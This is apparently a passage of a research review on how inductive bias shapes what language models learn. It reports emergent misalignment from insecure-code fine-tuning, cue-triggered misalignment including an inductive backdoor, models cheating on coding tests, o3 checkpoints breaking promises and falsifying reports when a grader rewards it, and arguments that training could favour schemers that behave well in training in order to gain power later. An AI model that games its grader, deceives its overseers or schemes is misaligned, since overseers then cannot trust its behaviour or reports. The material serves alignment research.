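The team first trained a small network on strings of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the spurious feature. When the target was the presence of a 1, which took about 290 bits, the network stopped relying on the 2 once 0.1 per cent of the examples were counterexamples. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, which took about 398,000 bits, the network still made errors after a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

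They then fine-tuned pretrained language models on 20 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Each set paired a rule of grammar with a spurious cue, such as sentence length. The easier the rule was to detect relative to the cue, the less evidence a model needed before it judged the sentences almost perfectly. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the evidence needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier to detect than the cue, the models used the rule even if the two always occurred together in training. The rule and the cue then fitted the training data equally well, so this preference is an inductive bias in the strict sense.

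Lovering and colleagues point out that they did not show extractability to be the cause, since they did not vary it while keeping the task fixed. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) comes closer to such a test by varying how much text RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was pretrained on. The fine-tuning data fitted two simple rules equally well, one about grammar and one about surface features. RoBERTa tended to follow the grammatical rule only after pretraining on a large amount of text, so a model can acquire an inductive bias from data.

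### Film reviews written for reward

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested the same two predictions with rewards instead of labels. They used GPT-2, which is very small by current standards. GPT-2 continued film reviews from their openings, and a second model scored how positive the text was. PPO training rewarded positive text if the target feature was present and negative text if it was not.

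In one version of the task, every review began with a rating. The target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating. This gives four kinds of prompt:

| Features present | Example opening | Rewarded tone | Tone if the model goes by "review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8/10 review: | positive | positive |
| Neither | 3/10: | negative | negative |
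| Spurious only | 2/10 review: | negative | positive |
| Target only | 9/10: | positive | negative |

Prompts with only the target feature appeared in testing but never in training. The evidence, *p*, was the share of training prompts with only the spurious feature. The team divided the rest equally between prompts with both features and prompts with neither. If *p* were 5 per cent, 1,000 training prompts would include 50 with only the spurious feature, 475 with both and 475 with neither.

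When *p* was zero, models could earn the full training reward by using either feature. On test prompts that separated the features, models earned more reward when the target feature was easier to extract than the other one. The training reward cannot explain this difference, but extractability measured before fine-tuning predicted it.

GPT-2 also needed more evidence for harder targets. With the easiest targets, it needed no evidence to earn a high reward on spurious-only prompts. It needed 1 per cent in a task based on the words "film" and "movie", 5 per cent in the rating task and 50 per cent in a task that involved counting spaces.

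The last figure probably overstates what GPT-2 learned. At 50 per cent evidence, three-quarters of the training prompts call for negative text. In the space-counting task, GPT-2's reward fell sharply on prompts with both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Such a policy earns a high reward on spurious-only prompts without detecting the target. On target-only prompts, more evidence clearly helped in the rating task but not in most of the other tasks.

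The team also discarded runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, taking this as a sign that training had not converged. This filter would remove a model that always writes positive text but keep one that always writes negative text, so the remaining runs may be skewed. The experiments also used only one pair of features at a time. They support the general prediction better than the exact percentages. But they avoid the main weakness of the CoinRun experiments, in which nobody measured beforehand which policy was easier for the network to learn.

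### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves far outside the task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each answer contained only code, and the code had a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new requests.

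Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, as scored by another model, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, it suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to take. The rate was about 50 per cent with GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

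The team compared these models with several controls. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. A third group was trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. This group also showed no similar misalignment on the standard questions. The team therefore suggested that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content.

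Two findings suggest that the fine-tuning did more than erode the model's safety training. The secure-code control involved similar training but did not have the same effect. Betley's team also found emergent misalignment in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had received no safety training, although they had to embed the questions in a coding task because this model answered everything with code. Erosion may still contribute. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more.

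The insecure-code data are underspecified because they fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act against the user's interests". Both rules lead to the same kind of answer to every coding request in training, but to different answers to the bored user. Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and not directed at a goal. That distinction does not affect an explanation by inductive bias, which only has to account for why training favours the broad rule.

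### Why the broad rule and not the narrow one?

According to Zhang and colleagues, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) uses measures of efficiency and stability to show that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one. The two solutions correspond to different directions in the model's activations, and fine-tuning finds the general one by default.

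Zhang's team looked for a training schedule that would produce a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and varied how the step size changed during training, including schedules that raised it repeatedly. No schedule produced clearly better behaviour on unrelated questions at a similar or lower training loss. This result is consistent with a strong bias towards the broad solution, but also with there being no easily reached narrow solution that fits the data as well. In that case, training would favour the broad solution partly because it fits better, and inductive bias would explain less of the result.

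Researchers can also study the bias by predicting which prompts will draw misaligned answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, recorded each model's activations on the training prompts and 822 test prompts before fine-tuning, and used them to measure how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, test prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

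These correlations overstate how predictable individual prompts are, because the team averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported only the best-performing layer of each network. For the three bad-advice data sets, prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for harmful answers, but open-endedness does not explain the result for insecure code. As with extractability, the team made the measurement before the training whose effects it predicted.

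The format of the training data also matters. When Li's team rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the topic and the type of request separately. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers of one kind, such as medical advice, and tested them on three topics and four types of request. Misalignment spread more readily to the same type of request on another topic than to another type of request on the same topic.

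### Misalignment that depends on a cue

If fine-tuning favours the broadest rule that fits, adding harmless examples should make the learned rule narrower, because a model that is always harmful no longer fits the data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model often learns a rule that is still broad but applies only when a cue is present.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a set of recipes. Of these, 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

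In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25.0 per cent when an instruction told it to format its answers as Python strings. With the same instruction, the rate was 22.3 per cent when only 20 per cent of the mixture was insecure code.

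Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning reduces the training loss in two ways, by changing the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies tied to a context. Harmless examples mainly remove the general change. They work much as the spurious-only prompts did for GPT-2, by providing evidence against the rule "always be harmful" but not against "be harmful when the prompt looks like code". When the prompt does look like code, the model still gives harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming, so the rule it has learned is still broader than the task requires.

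A test that leaves out the cue can also miss misalignment. Training on insecure code for teaching purposes had seemed harmless in the original study, but GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question came with a similar classroom explanation. The same prompt had almost no effect on GPT-4o, so the result depends on the model.

### Did pretraining already link these traits?

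A rival explanation is that the model learned during pretraining that certain traits go together. In the stories and discussions in its training text, people who slip flaws into other people's code may also give malicious advice. Fine-tuning on one trait would then bring out the others.

The clearest example comes from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), by Betley and colleagues, which Dubiński's team build on. The training set contained 90 personal questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. When a prompt used that format, GPT-4.1 often claimed to be Hitler and became broadly misaligned; otherwise it behaved normally. Since a liking for Wagner does not imply any political view, the model must have used what it had learned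 earlier to connect the answers to Hitler, and Hitler to the rest of the behaviour.

The link is less obvious for insecure code, so researchers have looked for it inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, a pattern of activations that can steer the model towards misalignment. In the pretraining data, quotations from morally questionable characters activated it most strongly.

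Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Artificially strengthening one feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Because the models' pretraining data is undisclosed, the team instead searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

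But fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers derived from them did. This weakens the simple idea that villainous text is enough to cause it. It does not refute the pretraining explanation, because a model can learn from a story how villains talk without learning to answer users that way. Li's finding about format suggests the same caution.

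Li and colleagues argue against the idea that the model adopts a general evil persona. Instructing a model to act evil also made it harmful, but the harm did not consistently decrease with distance from the insecure-code data, whereas after fine-tuning it did. The average correlation between harm and distance was −0.08 for instructed models and −0.75 for fine-tuned ones. However, the correlation under instruction varied widely across the four models tested. In Olmo, it was −0.66 under the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so this measure did not distinguish the two.

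Li's team also has stronger evidence. Earlier work had suggested that different harmful data sets shift models' activations in a common direction. The team found very similar directions for bad medical and financial advice, but almost unrelated ones for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent. Models may learn several clusters of harmful behaviour instead of one persona.

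### Earlier training as a source of bias

The pretraining explanation and the inductive-bias explanation are compatible, because inductive bias can come from pretrained weights as well as from the architecture or the optimiser. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 coding examples starts from its pretrained weights. If those weights associate insecure code with malice, that association is part of the model's inductive bias and came from pretraining. Lovering's measure of extractability also reflects pretraining.

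If the bias came only from the architecture and the optimiser, changing the pretraining text would make no difference. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent, and adding documents about misaligned AI raised them. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. This is good evidence that pretraining text shapes a model's tendencies, but less direct evidence about emergent misalignment, which concerns how far a change spreads after narrow fine-tuning.

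Askin and colleagues tested that spread in an artificial language, where they controlled all the training. Each task had two coherent kinds of answer, and they labelled one aligned and the other misaligned. They pretrained a small transformer on a mixture of both, trained it to give aligned answers everywhere, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one domain.

On the hardest task, raising the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 per cent roughly doubled the spread to other domains, from about 7 to 15 per cent. The pretraining data therefore changed how the model generalised from the same fine-tuning examples. But on the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15 and 18 per cent whatever the pretraining mixture. The "misaligned" answers in this language have no harmful meaning and no association with villains, so a link between human vices cannot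 explain why they spread. Askin's team suggest that a model uses the same computations for a well-learned task in every domain, so changing its answers in one domain changes them in the others.

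## Reward-seeking in language models and the argument about scheming

When developers train a language model with rewards, they usually use an automatic grader, such as a set of software tests or another model, to score each answer. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both policies give the same answers, so developers cannot tell them apart from training scores.

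More varied training corrected the CoinRun agents, because an agent that always runs right loses reward when the coin is somewhere else, but it may not correct reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a reward-seeking model and one that does what the developers wanted can behave identically whenever they are graded. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict loses no reward, however unusual the task. If the grader makes mistakes, it can earn more reward than the model that does what the developers wanted.

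### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark's team therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether their behaviour changed accordingly. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such prompt as a test and wrote its code in the style that users were said to prefer.

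The team instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if some claim were true. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains that these documents described only what the grader or another party preferred, and not AI models acting on those preferences, because a model could simply have imitated that behaviour.

Early trials showed that teaching one preference was not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, may infer that users like them too. The team therefore gave two parties opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

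grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* − rate of *f* when the other party wants *f*,

where *f* is a feature such as using comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the users has a negative gap.

The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. The team chose three coding-style choices with no correct answer, so that the models had little reason of their own to prefer either option. They usually reported the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of rate / (1 − rate), because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 per cent can't move much closer to that limit.

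To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model leaned further towards the grader, so training had still moved it towards users. The change in the gap is therefore more informative than its sign.

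The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, which had not learned to cheat as thoroughly, the gap rose from 2 to 15.

### Four stages of one training run

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the three other parties grew in the grader's favour from the early to the late checkpoints,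 while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

These results are evidence against a general change in how o3 responded to authorities. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, which would enlarge an existing preference for the grader but leave a near-zero preference unchanged. The team examined this explanation and several others, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the growth.

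A further experiment on honesty required a model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool it needed to finish its task. Beforehand, one copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task above all else while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Another copy had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
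|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before the fine-tuning as in the condition where it reached 87 per cent, so the documents describing a grader who rewards honesty had the larger effect. The model's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed honesty would be rewarded.

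The four checkpoints all come from one run, and the trend may not hold in others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a smaller replication, compared the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. The two results are compatible if reward-seeking depends on the starting model or on the mixture of training tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the trend in o3 is due to inductive bias. If o3's graders always rewarded the intended behaviour, reward-seeking earned no more than that behaviour did, so something else must have favoured it. If they sometimes rewarded cheating, reward-seeking earned more, and the reward itself explains at least part of the trend. Separating the effect of reward from that of inductive bias would require knowing how often the graders were wrong.

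### How a trait spreads during training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies such trends more generally. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and they report verifying it across several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

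*Physics of RL*, an earlier online post, reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler model, which shows how this could happen. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking and those that do not. The expected reward is

r = p·a + (1 − p)·b,

where p is the probability of reward-seeking, a is the average reward when the model does it, and b is the average reward when it does not. The post calls b the local skill, because it rests on habits that may work in only one environment.

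Suppose that training follows the gradient of r, and that p and b each depend on an adjustable number, their log-odds. Calculus then gives the strength with which training pushes on each number:

push towards reward-seeking = p(1 − p)(a − b)

push towards better local skill = (1 − p)·b(1 − b).

Suppose a language model thinks about its grader in 1 per cent of attempts, and earns 0.7 on average when it does and 0.5 when it does not. The push towards reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.00198. The push towards better local skill is 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2475, which is 125 times as strong. If the average reward from thinking about the grader stays at 0.7, and the frequency of reward-seeking and the local skill are equally easy to change, the local skill will reach 0.7 long before reward-seeking becomes common. Reward-seeking then has no advantage and stops spreading.

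Now suppose the same number of attempts is spread over 125 environments, and that reward-seeking carries over fully between them while local skills do not carry over at all. Each local skill gets 1/125 of the practice, so it improves 125 times more slowly. Reward-seeking spreads as fast as before, so the two now start at the same pace. If the language model had thought about its grader in only 0.1 per cent of attempts, matching their starting pace would have required 1,250 environments.

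*Physics of RL* finds the same kind of trade-off in simulations of its fuller model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. This assumes that reward-seeking initially earns more reward on average than local skills do and transfers at least as well.

Inductive bias enters this model in several places. The starting value of p comes from earlier training, and how easily each trait is learned and how well it carries over depend on the network and the optimiser. But a − b is a difference in reward, and if it is zero, training does not favour reward-seeking under the first formula, however varied that training is.

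The starting value of p matters a great deal because p(1 − p) is small when a trait is rare. Training can only reinforce reasoning that the language model sometimes produces. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's properties before reinforcement learning shape what the training reinforces.

*Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its model too seriously. Its simplifications include sorting every attempt into one of two kinds and treating reward-seeking as a single number. It proposes building small language models in which researchers can set or measure the skill gap and the transfer between environments, and checking whether the trait spreads as predicted. One reader of the post observed that arithmetic probably carries over between environments without being a form of reward-seeking. Varied training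 should therefore favour many general skills, including the ones developers want.

### The argument that training favours schemers

A model may also seek reward as a means to another goal. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a model a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Such a model has a goal that extends beyond the current training episode, and it understands that its developers might change that goal if it performs badly. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues had discussed a closely related possibility called deceptive alignment. Carlsmith estimated the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers used fairly standard methods to train goal-directed models that understood their own situation.

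The counting argument is one reason to take the possibility of scheming seriously. A model that does well in training because it wants what its developers want needs a fairly specific goal, and so does a model that does well because it wants the grader's approval. But a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour in training would serve most of them. Many more possible goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour.

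The simplicity argument, which Hubinger set out in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, also starts from the fact that different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. The intended goal may be complicated, because it has to reflect what people want. Some of the goals that would lead to scheming are much simpler, so a strong simplicity bias might favour a schemer.

A schemer needs extra computation, and perhaps extra machinery, to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, whereas a model with the intended goal can pursue it directly. Hubinger accepted that a preference for fast computation would count against deception. Carlsmith thought a schemer's goal and the intended goal probably differed little in simplicity, because an advanced model already represents many concepts and may need little extra information to make one of them its goal.

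Description length shows how the two arguments combine. Suppose that a model's probability before training is proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its length in bits, and that the candidates differ only in their goals and in whether they scheme. As an invented example, let the intended goal take 40 bits and a thousand other goals take 30 bits each. Models with these other goals scheme by behaving well for now, a strategy that takes another 15 bits. Each schemer is then 2⁵ = 32 times less probable than the intended model, but the thousand schemers together are about 31 times more probable. If the strategy takes 25 bits, the schemers together are only 3 per cent as probable as the intended model. Whether scheming is more probable therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a language model.

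### Counting goals or counting weights

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that an argument of the same form leads to a false conclusion. Far more functions overfit than generalise, because a network that generalises well has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. By counting alone, one would expect deep networks to fail on new data, but they usually do not.

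The Boolean networks, for example, did far better on simple targets than a function picked at random from those that fit the training data, because their prior over functions is uneven. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possible goals provides no information about scheming without evidence about which goals training produces.

They also question whether a network has the kind of goal the counting argument assumes, which is a separate part that could be swapped for another while the rest of the system stayed the same. If a network is instead a collection of habits that training shaped in particular contexts, there may be no such part to count. The maze network that Mini and colleagues examined somewhat supports this view, because its behaviour depended on a mixture of cues for the cheese and the corner. But that network was small and could not plan around its own training, so it is limited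 evidence about a model that can.

Hubinger answered that the argument should count weight settings or programs, not functions. This gives simple functions a larger share of the count, so the argument no longer predicts that networks overfit. The question is then whether schemers or models with the intended goal occupy more of the weight space that fits the training data. This is a better question, but it makes the counting argument a claim about inductive bias, which needs evidence. The revised argument also leaves out the optimiser, which Peleg and Hein found to matter in small networks.

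The comparison with overfitting is also limited because an overfitted network does poorly on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, whereas a schemer would do well on them. Deep learning's success on such examples shows that networks have a useful bias, but not that this bias favours the intended goal over other motives that lead to the same answers.

Carlsmith distinguished a strict counting argument, which spreads probability over goals in proportion to their number, from a looser one that he found more persuasive. In the looser version, there seem to be many ways to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is reason to think training avoids it. This version does not require every goal to be equally likely, but it gives no particular probability, and "many ways" still depends on how one divides up the possibilities.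 Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, for instance, argues that focusing only on reward leaves out similar motivations that are at least as plausible, and adding them changes the list of alternatives to scheming.

### Which evidence could decide?

The experiments on o3 are relevant to one step of the argument. They suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes the grader rewards, even against its developers' wishes. *Physics of RL* treats reasoning about reward as necessary for deceptive alignment, because a model cannot protect its goals from training without considering what training rewards. One reader of the post replied that a model might protect its goals only from evaluations, to keep its developers from retraining it or deciding not to release it.

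The experiments do not show that o3 had goals beyond the episode. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include models that want approval either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A rise in the grader gap is therefore consistent with scheming but does not favour it over an ordinary desire for reward.

A change to the method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* might distinguish a model that seeks approval to protect a later goal from one that seeks the score for its own sake. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that the grader's verdicts affect how its developers will train it later, and another copy that the verdicts affect only the current score. A model protecting a later goal should follow the grader less closely in the second case, whereas one that seeks the score for its own sake should not. In the online discussion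 of the paper, one of its authors suggested using the method to look for other dispositions, including secret loyalties, but said the team had done little to explore this.

Such tests rely on a model having reasonably stable beliefs about its situation. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities-focused training, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about oversight that researchers could not tell whether the models believed they were in training or in a test. If the documents change one belief but the model suspects that someone planted it, the gap will be hard to interpret.

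Evidence from a model's activations depends less on what the model writes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is causal evidence that the model used information about the grader, but it does not show why the model sought reward.

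The simplicity argument needs a different kind of test. Researchers could train some small models to pursue the intended goal and others to pursue a hidden one while behaving equally well, then compare how much weight space surrounds each kind. Elliott and colleagues made a similar comparison between mice that headed for a corner and mice that looked for cheese. Even if schemers took up more space, researchers would still have to show that ordinary training reaches them. To do so, they would need to train many copies from different random seeds, without building in the hidden goal, and record how often it appears.

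Such an experiment should also vary the starting model, because Tice and colleagues found that pretraining text can have a lasting effect on how misaligned a model is. If pretraining text has a similar effect on scheming, the probability of scheming is not a fixed property of neural networks, and one cannot calculate it by counting goals.
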